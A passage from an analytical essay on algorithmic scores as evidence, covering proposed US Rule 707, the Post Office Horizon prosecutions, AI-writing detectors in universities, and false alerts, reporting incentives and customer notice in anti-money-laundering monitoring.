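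| Reasons badly | The designers made a bad assumption | Robodebt's averaging of yearly income | A description of the method, test results |
| Speaks unclearly | The output doesn't convey what it measures | "High risk", with no probability | The threshold and its error rate |

Machines do sometimes "lie". Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

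Since nobody can cross-examine the machine, Roth would let the other side use it before the trial. A claimant's lawyer could enter the same claim with a different postcode and see whether the score falls. Journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model in much the same way, using made-up claimants. Roth would also have the prosecution hand over the machine's earlier outputs, as it must with a witness's earlier statements, and in some cases call the programmer to testify.

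A New York murder case shows why access matters. Two programs analysed the same DNA sample, and one found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Hillary, while the other found strong support. The judge excluded the second result in 2016, and Hillary was acquitted. If the prosecution had commissioned only the second program, the defence might never have known that the answer depended on the software.

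### Trade secrets in criminal trials

A company that sells such a program may refuse to let the defence examine it. In a California murder case, Martell Chubbs asked for the source code of TrueAllele, one of the two programs in the Hillary case. An appeal court ruled in 2015 that the maker, Cybergenetics, could withhold it as a trade secret. Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts shouldn't recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal trials.

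Trade secret law is meant to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and a defendant is not a competitor. Judges can already refuse irrelevant requests and order the defence's lawyers and experts not to share what they see. Rival companies in lawsuits routinely examine each other's secrets under such orders. The trade secret privilege goes further and can keep relevant evidence from the defence, so somebody facing prison may get less access than a company in a dispute over money.

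Companies reply that secrets leak anyway, because an expert who has read the code may later work for a competitor. They also say that disclosure would give them less reason to develop forensic tools. Neither point seems to justify a conviction that the defence couldn't properly challenge. A police force could also make disclosure a condition of buying the tool.

A better reply is that source code isn't very useful. Cybergenetics' founder, Mark Perlin, said that at ten lines an hour, reading the 170,000 lines of its DNA program, TrueAllele, would take eight and a half years. Testing a program on samples with known answers is a much quicker way to measure how often it is wrong, but it can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases. New York City's crime laboratory wrote its own DNA program, and in 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to give the code to the defence. The defence's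 expert found that the program discarded some data without notifying users. In 2021 an appeal court in New Jersey ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order.

Agencies that run fraud scores worry more about people gaming the score than about competitors, and Wexler's argument doesn't address that worry. Letting only the defence's lawyer and expert see how the score works mostly addresses it. If the agency can't accept even that, it can leave the score out and prove its case with other evidence, such as payslips.

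### The test for expert witnesses

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert witnesses. Whoever calls the expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Zierman's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* lists the factors that judges take from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

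Courts can test software's output fairly well when an expert relies on it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considered papers in May that describe two examples. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages estimate partly because the expert couldn't explain how a patent-scoring tool had calculated its scores. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state judge rejected calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The expert couldn't remember what he had asked it, and when the judge asked Copilot one question several times, the answers differed.

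A party can offer a machine's output without expert testimony. In a fraud case, an investigator might testify that the system flagged the claim. The judge may then treat the score as a fact the investigator observed and never ask whether the system is reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap and revised it in May 2026. The two versions have similar aims but differ in important details.

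| | Published draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered "without an expert witness", if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave it | The same, but only for "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Test | The court "may admit" the output only if it meets the four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out, with the burden on whoever offers the evidence |
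| Need for an expert | Not mentioned | "Ordinarily" required to explain the system, but other proof may do "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Exemption | "The output of simple scientific instruments" | Facts a judge can accept without proof |
| Warning the other side | Not mentioned | Reasonable notice required |

The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, a definition that would clearly cover a fraud score.

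At the first of two hearings in January 2026, critics told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the proposed rule wasn't needed yet. Thomas Allman, a retired corporate lawyer, had searched for cases and found almost nobody trying to introduce AI output without an expert. He thought anyone who tried would be a fool, because cross-examination would discredit them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, answered that police officers who merely "pressed the button" already introduce facial recognition results and that, foolish or not, this seemed to be working.

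They may both have been right, since Allman was mostly discussing chatbots in civil lawsuits, where each side wants a persuasive expert. At the second hearing, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that prosecutors often present evidence from licence plate readers and gunshot detectors through officers who can explain how they used the system but not how it reached its result. She said courts disagree about whether such officers need to qualify as experts. An investigator presenting a fraud score would be in the same position.

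Critics also objected that the draft would let in more bad evidence than it kept out. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, wrote to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that lawyers would read "may admit" as an invitation. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, urged the committee to reject the text for a similar reason in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). Roth, who advised the committee, told the second hearing that the loophole already exists and the rule would only add a test where there is none. She seems right about courts that already admit the evidence through an officer. LCJ's concern makes more sense for courts that now require an expert, but the revised draft largely addresses it by normally requiring one. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule.

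A party can satisfy the existing rule on authenticity by showing that a process "produces an accurate result", and some critics thought this made the rule sufficient. But *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, found only 19 federal opinions discussing that method between January 2020 and April 2026, and the side offering the evidence had used it in only two of them.

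Jeannine Kenney, who represents plaintiffs in antitrust cases, pointed out that someone suing over a bad algorithm, as a flagged person might, has to show the court what it produced and shouldn't have to prove that the other side's output was accurate. Capra said the rule wouldn't apply to such evidence. The wording could make that clearer. Otherwise, an agency might use the rule to keep its own faulty scores out of a lawsuit about them.

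The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule for now. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counts 59 written comments, of which 3 supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department said it would prefer no rule. The committee chose to discuss the revised version with technologists and lawyers at its autumn meeting before publishing it again.

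LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed that the October symposium also discuss how anyone could test AI evidence in front of a jury, after a judge has admitted it, with no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking. The *Texas Law Review* essay says no version of the rule could take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

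Even if the rule takes effect, it will do little for most people whom screening systems flag. They usually dispute decisions in benefit appeals and other administrative hearings, where the Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply. A judge could also find a score reliable enough to admit because the system's error rate is steady and measurable, even if most of the people it flags are honest.

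### The Post Office's computer

The revised rule also wouldn't cover ordinary accounting software, and such software caused one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them brought by the Post Office itself.

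English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement because it was impractical and most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people entered. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was some evidence that it wasn't.

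Formally, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused needed only enough evidence to raise the issue of a computer fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained evidence of faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the computer, but her expert witness never got all the data he asked for. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

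The presumption also leaves out how the cases were chosen. Suppose that each year the software runs correctly in 99.9 percent of branches and 1 sub-postmaster in 500 steals. Among 12,000 branches, there would be 24 thefts and 12 false shortfalls a year. A court would be right to think that the software almost always works, but a third of the shortfalls would be false. Over 15 years, 180 honest people would have to explain shortfalls caused by software errors.

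In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that the original version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to disclose known problems and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

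Reform of the presumption has been much slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025, and it was still in force at the end of that year. The ministry suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, out of any reform. That seems sensible, because making prosecutors prove every device reliable would bring back the old problem.

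A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, has proposed a compromise. Whoever relies on a computer's records would first hand over the list of known faults, the log of changes and any audits. They would not have to prove that the records are reliable unless those documents gave reason for doubt. The documents would have helped Misra more than a right to cross-examine somebody from Fujitsu, because her lawyers would have known what to ask. Joseph Zaki, a technologist who testified at the first Rule 707 hearing, made a similar suggestion for AI. He thinks that before anybody debates how the model works, judges should check that the other side can test what data the system processed.

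### AI-writing detectors

Universities have repeated some of the Post Office's mistakes, with less severe consequences. Some have accused students of using AI to write essays based only on a detector's score of how likely that is. Unlike an ordinary plagiarism check, the detector can't identify a source, so the student may have no specific evidence to rebut.

Early AI-text detectors were very poor. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test as AI-written. That figure is now out of date. In 2025 the economists Jabarian and Imas tested newer products on about 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, could keep false alarms below 1 in 200 and still catch nearly all the AI text. The others did worse, so a university can't use one product's result to defend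 another.

Even a very good AI detector makes mistakes when a university uses it on every essay. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the detector catches 900 of those 1,000, and each student submits 40 essays during a degree.

| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | False share of alerts | Honest student's chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 5% | 18% |
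| 0.1% | 9 | 1% | 4% |

The last column is calculated as if false flags on different essays were independent. In practice, the detector probably makes repeated errors on students with a certain writing style, so fewer students would get a false flag but some would get several. A panel might take the second or third flag as confirmation of the first when it is the same mistake again.

The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI, according to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. It dismissed about a quarter of all cases. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would alone produce a similar share of false flags if about 3 percent of essays broke the rules, although some allegations started in other ways. The university asked some students for notes and browsing histories to prove their innocence.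 It stopped using the detector in March 2025 and says it dismissed any case that had no other evidence.

In early 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had punished after a detector flagged his essay, finding that the university's decision had no valid basis. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints, published several AI cases in 2025 and upheld some of them. It considers whether the university followed a fair process, not whether the student cheated, so an upheld complaint doesn't prove that the detector was wrong.

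Even a correct detection may not prove misconduct. A student who writes an essay and then uses software to polish the English may submit text that AI partly wrote, and whether this is cheating depends on the course rules. Similarly, an overpayment doesn't prove fraud, but Michigan's system treated every overpayment as fraud. A teacher who suspects an essay can look at its earlier drafts or ask the student to explain the argument for ten minutes, which is the closest thing to cross-examination. A poor interview isn't conclusive, though, because the student may be nervous.

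### What a tribunal should ask

A tribunal can ask most of the important questions without any new rule. It needs to know the error rate at the threshold used to flag the person before it. A vendor may advertise an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for scores above 95, while the agency flags everyone above 70. If the agency doesn't know the error rate at its own threshold, the score shouldn't count against anybody.

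The tribunal also needs the base rate, which is the share of claimants who cheat. In the earlier example, a flag is 16 times as likely for a cheat as for an honest person. The chance that a flagged claimant is cheating is then 14 percent if 1 percent of claimants cheat, but 64 percent if 10 percent do. An agency that has never checked people at random can only guess the base rate.

Those figures mean little if the agency tested the system on people unlike the person in the case. The draft note to Rule 707 would have judges ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the tests took place in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. For example, a student writing in a second language could reasonably ask for the false positive rate among students who do the same.

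The person scored should see the data that went into the score, since a wrong date or someone else's payroll record is usually easier to find than a flaw in the model. The draft note also includes questions about what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. If the agency runs the same claim through the same version of the system and gets a different score, the tribunal should ignore both scores.

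Finally, the tribunal should look for evidence that doesn't come from the same source as the score. If a second, independent system also flagged the claimant, the probability would rise from 14 percent to 72 percent. But if the second system used the same data and repeated all of the first system's correct alerts and 90 percent of its false ones, its agreement would raise the probability only to about 15 percent. The Post Office had this problem because the branch accounts it used to confirm a shortfall came from Horizon.

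Bank statements, an employer's letter or the student's own drafts are much better corroboration. The tribunal doesn't need the score when these documents prove the allegation, and it should ask why when an agency could easily have obtained them but didn't.

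## Anti-money-laundering monitoring, where the customer may not be told

A flagged person can dispute a score only if they know about it, and bank customers often don't. Banks must check customers' payments for signs of money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money) and report anything suspicious to the authorities. In Britain, the United States and the EU, the law forbids banks to tell customers about these reports. Telling them, which British lawyers call *tipping off*, can be a crime.

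### From an alert to the police

Most large banks check payments against a set of rules, such as one that flags repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit. A match raises an alert. An analyst then dismisses it, passes it to colleagues who check customers' backgrounds, or files a *suspicious activity report*. The report goes to a national financial intelligence unit, which shares it with the police.

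The most useful figures for each step come from *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021). Redhead, a former HSBC intelligence chief, interviewed 63 experts for the paper. According to him, 70 to 95 percent of alerts are false, 2 to 10 percent lead to a report, and under 10 percent of reports are of immediate use to the police.

The 95 percent figure is widely quoted in the industry, often as a "false positive rate". For the range as a whole, Redhead cites reports by four consultancies (PwC, Bain, EY and McKinsey), the oldest from 2010. His interviewees mostly said 80 to 90 percent. Nobody seems to have published a count of alerts that could be the primary source for the 95 percent. These figures count an alert as false if the bank's own analyst thought the activity was neither unusual nor suspicious, so they measure how often analysts disagree with the rules.

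The figures for police use are weaker. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10 percent of reports were likely to have immediate value to investigators. Former senior police officials whom Redhead interviewed for an earlier study guessed 1 to 2 percent.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, covers 19 American banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up enquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of reports led to one.

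Here is what these figures imply for 10,000 alerts.

| | Redhead, worst case | Redhead, best case | Bank Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that analysts call false | 9,500 | 7,000 | Not given |
| Reports filed | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reports the police can use at once, or follow up | 2 | 100 | 16 |

The last column is rough because it applies a median across banks to their combined total, and several alerts can lead to one report. The averages also don't show the large differences between kinds of business. Redhead cites an EY survey in which 14 percent of alerts led to a report in retail banking, compared with 0.2 percent in capital markets.

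A report that nobody follows up may still be useful, since the police can search for it years later. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the American financial intelligence unit, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and more than 63 million searches of its data. In about 70 percent of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened, the main suspect already appeared in a suspicious activity report, but only about 10 percent of their cases began with one.

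In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) considers the second figure the important one. Anthony, a critic of the system at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if the reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone, the police should get a warrant instead. The title is somewhat unfair because most of the 28.7 million are routine reports of large cash transactions, which imply no suspicion, and the 275 is an estimate for a single agency. Even so, 275 investigations out of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports would be about 1 in 17,000.

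The FBI's figures are better but still low. FinCEN lists about 8,300 people under investigation in five FBI programmes who appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, 0.4 percent of the year's total. FinCEN also reports that 91 percent of users it surveyed found the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime, though it acknowledges a low response rate.

US agencies already have a more targeted method. Through FinCEN, they can ask banks for matching accounts when they reasonably suspect someone of money laundering or terrorism. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies named 6,883 people and companies in these requests and got 64,259 matches. This method finds only people the police already know about, which is the main argument for also making banks report suspicious activity.

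### Why the false alarms persist

Some of the waste comes from poor management. One of Redhead's interviewees regularly visited medium-sized banks that had left their monitoring software on its factory settings. But Redhead thinks the main cause is the task itself. A bank sees only its own part of a chain of payments, and rarely learns whether a customer was a launderer. One specialist told him that "launderers don't leave a calling card," whereas a victim of card fraud phones the bank.

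Banks also have strong reasons to report too much. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all on TD Bank for failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. In 2020, FinCEN fined a former executive of U.S. Bank after the bank had limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle. Choosing a threshold that gives reviewers enough time is sensible for an agency but may be illegal for an American bank.

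Reporting an honest customer costs a bank little beyond staff time. American law protects the bank from being sued over the report, and no regulator fines it for the mistake. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that found an average of 21.41 hours of work per report. That is ten times FinCEN's estimate, which leaves out most of the work done before filling in the form.

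Suppose a report costs the bank $1,000, and failing to report a launderer costs it $50,000 on average, allowing for the small chance that anybody finds out. The bank should then report anyone with more than a 2 percent chance of being a launderer. If it also had to pay $5,000 for the harm to each innocent customer it reported, the threshold would rise to about 11 percent.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, writes in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks report activity whenever they can't fully verify that it is legitimate, and that they have gradually lowered the threshold for filing. They also avoid changing a rule if the new version would have missed any past suspicious activity report (SAR), which the group calls "no SAR left behind". The banks want lighter supervision, so this account is partly a complaint about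 their regulators, but the behavior it describes is consistent with the banks' incentives.

### How higher fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this formally. The bank can pay to examine a payment, which gives it an imperfect warning sign. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

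Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are laundering, and the warning sign appears for 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones. If the bank reports only payments with a warning sign, it files 180 reports, half of them correct. The government investigates each payment in proportion to how suspicious it is. If its chance of uncovering the truth equals the probability of laundering, that chance is 50 percent for a reported payment and 1.2 percent for any other. The government then uncovers the truth about 100 payments, 45 of which are laundering.

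If the fine is very high, the bank reports all 1,000 payments to be safe. The government then learns nothing from a report, so it gives every payment a 10 percent chance. It still uncovers the truth about 100 payments, but only 10 of them are laundering, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

The bank starts reporting payments without a warning sign when

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that such a payment is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government uncovers it if the bank stays silent, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report. If a report costs $100, the fine that triggers this is about $672,000. The fine also has to be high enough to make the bank examine payments at all. If that costs another $100 per payment, it must be at least about $108,000. Any fine between the two produces useful reports.

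This range disappears if a report costs the bank less than about $14 in this example, because any fine large enough to make the bank examine payments would also make it report all of them. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, so that they pay for making the other reports less useful.

He also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it to report. If the harm in the example rose by half, the largest fine that would not make the bank report everything would fall to about $448,000. By this reasoning, the US was wrong to raise fines after the September 2001 attacks.

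The model assumes that banks can report only whether they are suspicious, not how suspicious they are. If each report carried a reliable probability, the government could set aside the weak ones, and extra reports would do much less damage. The model also ignores harm to the people reported. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, the former US presidential candidate, whom a bank wrongly reported for money laundering. Counting this harm would strengthen the case for a fee.

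The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that in the US, fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, but prosecutors could have changed their priorities for other reasons. Two Italian studies reach opposite conclusions. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) used data on inspections and on what investigators did with each report. It found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, including more that were useful to investigators. *Are Bankers Crying Wolf* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found that banks sacrificed accuracy for deterrence and were likely to over-report.

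These findings may be compatible, because an inspector can teach a bank to look for better evidence and a larger fine can't. Gara and colleagues found some signs that inspections improved banks' screening skills. More useful reports can also come with more reports on innocent people. If a bank goes from 100 reports to 150 and a tenth are useful both times, the police get 5 more useful reports and 45 more customers are wrongly put under suspicion.

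### What machine learning has changed

In 2020 Martin Jullum and colleagues published one of the first studies to use real data from a large bank, Norway's DNB. They trained a model on ordinary payments, payments whose alerts staff had dismissed, and payments the bank had reported. The model ranked payments better than the bank's existing system. They also found that leaving dismissed alerts out of the training data, as researchers often did, made the model worse. The model learned to predict whether the bank would report a payment, because the researchers had no record of which payments were really laundering.

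Newer results look much better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, that looks for *money mules*, people who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on. The model uses 280 variables, and a language model writes the analyst a short explanation of each alert. Three full-time analysts used the system for one month.

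| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

If these results hold up, the bank found twice as many money mules while bothering fewer than half as many innocent customers. That would be an unusually clear improvement, because catching more mules normally means bothering more innocent customers.

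One reason for caution is that analysts decided which alerts were correct after reading an explanation of why the customer looked guilty, and reviewers tend to follow such advice. It is also unclear whether the rules and the model were applied to the same customers in the same month. Zhang and colleagues write that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week over four weeks, which doesn't match the 302 alerts. The model's variables include the number of police orders the bank has received about the customer, and police seizure orders are one of the two sources of the training labels, so some correct alerts may concern people the police had already found.

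The bank doesn't know how many mules it missed. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate about 100. In tests on past data the model caught 82 percent of mules, but those tests included only cases that somebody had reviewed, which is the selective labels problem again.

Mules are easier to find than most launderers, because their victims complain and the police follow the money. Other laundering leaves far less evidence to learn from, so a bank shouldn't expect 89 percent there. A confirmed mule isn't necessarily a criminal. Age affected the model's scores more than any other variable, and older people scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. If so, some of the correct alerts concern people whom criminals had deceived, and a phone call would serve these customers better than closing their accounts.

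Language models may eventually do more than explain alerts. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert. The system must cite a document for every important claim and list evidence against its recommendation. The researchers then change a detail, such as by removing a payment to a risky account, and check whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly.

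The citations were valid 98 percent of the time, and the system scored 0.76 out of 1 on the test with changed details. It scored 0.62 for escalating the right alerts, a measure that combines the share of escalations that were correct with the share of serious cases it caught. If those two shares were equal, 38 of every 100 escalations would be wrong, and the system would miss 38 of every 100 alerts that needed escalating. All the data were synthetic, so we can learn little from the results about a real bank's customers.

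At OCBC, the language model sometimes exaggerated how much a variable had mattered, occasionally by a factor of ten. The bank tested the model's explanations on 20 alerts, all about confirmed mules. It didn't test whether a fluent explanation makes an innocent customer look guilty, which is the more important question for customers who aren't mules.

### What the models learn from

Most of these systems learn from analysts' decisions or filed reports. A model that copied the analysts perfectly would score 100 percent on such data but be no better than they are at finding launderers. If banks report too much because they fear fines, a model trained on their reports will learn to report too much as well.

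Public test data have a similar problem. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) counts an account as suspicious if it took part in at least one flagged payment. Both the sender and the recipient get the label, so a shop that unknowingly sold something to a launderer is labeled the same way as the launderer. The researchers say the label doesn't mean both accounts are to blame, but a bank that bought a product because of its score on such data might not notice the distinction.

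Reporting one person can also raise other people's scores. OCBC's model scores customers partly on how many of their contacts the bank has reported and the value of payments linked to those contacts. This makes sense when the reports are right, but if 9 in 10 are wrong, a customer can get a higher score for paying rent to a landlord whom the bank once reported by mistake, and neither of them can find out.

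The Wolfsberg Group suggests training on a wider range of cases, including those where the police later demanded a customer's records. Such demands are better labels than the bank's own reports, but they are not proof, and they take time to arrive. A bank could also recheck a random sample of its alerts, including dismissed ones, as DWP could with its refusals. But even a thorough investigation can't always prove that money came from a crime.

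### The customer who made the bank prove its suspicion

In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can't safely make it without the authorities' consent. The bank reports its suspicion to the National Crime Agency, which has seven working days to refuse. If the agency refuses, the payment stays frozen for another 31 days, and a court can then add up to 186 more, for a total of about seven months. Throughout, the bank must not say anything that might reveal the report and harm an investigation.

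In 2006, Jayesh Shah tried to send $28 million from HSBC's private bank in London to Switzerland. The bank suspected that the money was criminal and reported him. According to *Claim against bank arising from suspicious activity reports fails*, a note on the case by the law firm Brett Wilson, the bank made four more reports over the next five months. Shah, who had businesses in Zimbabwe, said that the authorities there heard about the delays and froze and seized his assets, and that he lost over $300 million as a result. He and his wife sued the bank.

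A judge first dismissed most of the claim without a trial, but in 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank had to prove it had really suspected him. This helped customers, because otherwise a bank could defend any delay just by saying it had been suspicious. But the bank had to prove only that somebody there had the suspicion, not that it was reasonable. English law defines suspicion as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the facts exist.

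The Shahs also wanted to know who had suspected them. HSBC handed over internal messages with the employees' names removed. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011), another law firm's briefing, reports that the Court of Appeal accepted the redactions and suggested that the bank had disclosed more than it had to. How much a bank must disclose to establish its suspicion depends on the case.

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, Supperstone (2012) found for the bank. He held that a bank's contract with its customer contains unwritten terms letting it refuse a payment while it waits for consent and withhold information that might tip the customer off. According to Mondaq's *Shah v HSBC concludes in vindication for banks*, he thought that if HSBC had answered Shah's questions, it would have been admitting that it had reported him.

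Few customers could afford more than four years of litigation, as Shah could. Since 2015, anyone who reports suspected money laundering in good faith has also been protected from civil liability for the report, so a customer suing today would probably have to show bad faith.

It is unclear how the case applies to a bank that relies on a model. HSBC won because its reporting officer persuaded the judge that he had been suspicious. An officer who files every report the software recommends without reading it might struggle to persuade a judge of that. Banks therefore have a legal reason to keep people involved, even though the legal threshold for suspicion is very low.

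### Closing the account

Reporting a customer doesn't oblige a bank to close the account, but the bank often decides that the customer is no longer worth the risk. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, banks closed over 343,000 accounts in 2021-22, compared with about 45,000 five years earlier. A closure can stop someone from receiving wages or paying rent, so it is much more harmful than a report that nobody reads. If a closure is as harmful as the penalty in the earlier table, a bank would need to be 91 percent sure of wrongdoing before closing an account, but it may have only a suspicion that is more than fanciful.

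Under new British rules for contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank that closes an account generally has to give 90 days' notice instead of two months, explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. The bank can close the account faster if it reasonably suspects serious crime, and it doesn't have to give reasons if that would break the law. The rules therefore help customers flagged by a monitoring system less than those dropped for commercial reasons.

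American customers have less protection. Federal law doesn't generally require a bank to explain why it closed a current account or to give a fixed period of notice. An executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order may help a gun shop or a church, but not someone whose cash deposits matched a monitoring rule.

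Article 76 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks make decisions with automated systems, including AI, under three conditions. The systems may use only data the bank collected through its customer checks under the regulation. A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer. The customer must be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

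This rule is better than most of those described so far, because it covers account closures and requires human intervention that is more than a formality. But its exception is difficult to apply, because silence can reveal that the bank filed a report. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts a year, 300 of them after a report. If it explains only the other 700 closures, any customer who gets no explanation will know that the bank reported them. The bank could hide this by also withholding explanations for 300 closures unrelated to any report. A customer who hears nothing would then have a 50 percent chance of having been reported, but 300 people would lose an explanation that the law meant them to have.

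### What can replace notice

Banks can often ask a customer about a transaction without mentioning a report. If an analyst can't explain a £9,000 deposit, the bank can phone the customer and ask where it came from, as banks do in routine checks. American rules keep the report secret but not the underlying transactions. The safest time to ask is before the bank has filed anything, because asking afterwards is more likely to reveal the report.

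Suppose 40 of the 400 reports in the earlier example concern real launderers. If the bank first asks all 400 customers to explain the money, perhaps 90 percent of the 360 honest ones can do so, and 10 percent of the launderers send convincing forgeries. The bank then files 72 reports, and half of them are right, up from a tenth. The police miss 4 launderers, and the other 36 know that the bank is looking into them. That could do serious harm if they are part of a large network, so a bank should skip the question when it suspects organised crime. For most alerts asking looks worthwhile, and holding the payment until the customer answers limits the damage.

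Once a bank has filed a report, somebody else has to examine the evidence on the customer's behalf. In Britain the Financial Ombudsman Service can look at material that a bank gives it in confidence and decide whether closing the account was fair. This is probably the best substitute, because it is free and the ombudsman can order compensation. But customers have to complain without knowing what the bank suspects, so they can't point out that it has confused them with a cousin of the same name. Courts in terrorism cases require that the person be told the gist of the allegations. Doing the same here would solve the problem, but telling the customer the gist could be a crime.

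A judge is involved only when the NCA wants more time. The court must be satisfied that the investigation is moving quickly and that the extension is reasonable, but it can exclude the customer from part of the hearing. A special advocate could argue for the customer during that part, and the cost would be easier to justify than in a benefit case because the sums are often large.

Individual complaints won't show how often banks are wrong, so regulators should check closures at random. An inspector could draw 300 accounts that a bank closed over suspected crime and contact the customers as part of a general review of closures, without mentioning any report. If 90 of the closures were unjustified, the share among all the bank's closures over suspected crime would be 30 percent, give or take about 5 points. The regulator could publish that figure for each bank, along with differences by nationality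 and age, without revealing who had been reported. Publication would also give banks a reason to care about false alarms, which fines for missed reports don't.

Lawmakers could also require delayed notice for customers who lost an account, perhaps five years after a report that led to no investigation, just as American law usually requires the authorities to tell people after a wiretap has ended. Some criminals would learn which payments had exposed them, although that information would be less useful after five years. Notifying everyone who is reported would be impractical, since American institutions alone file 4.8 million reports a year, and most of the people reported never suffer any consequence.

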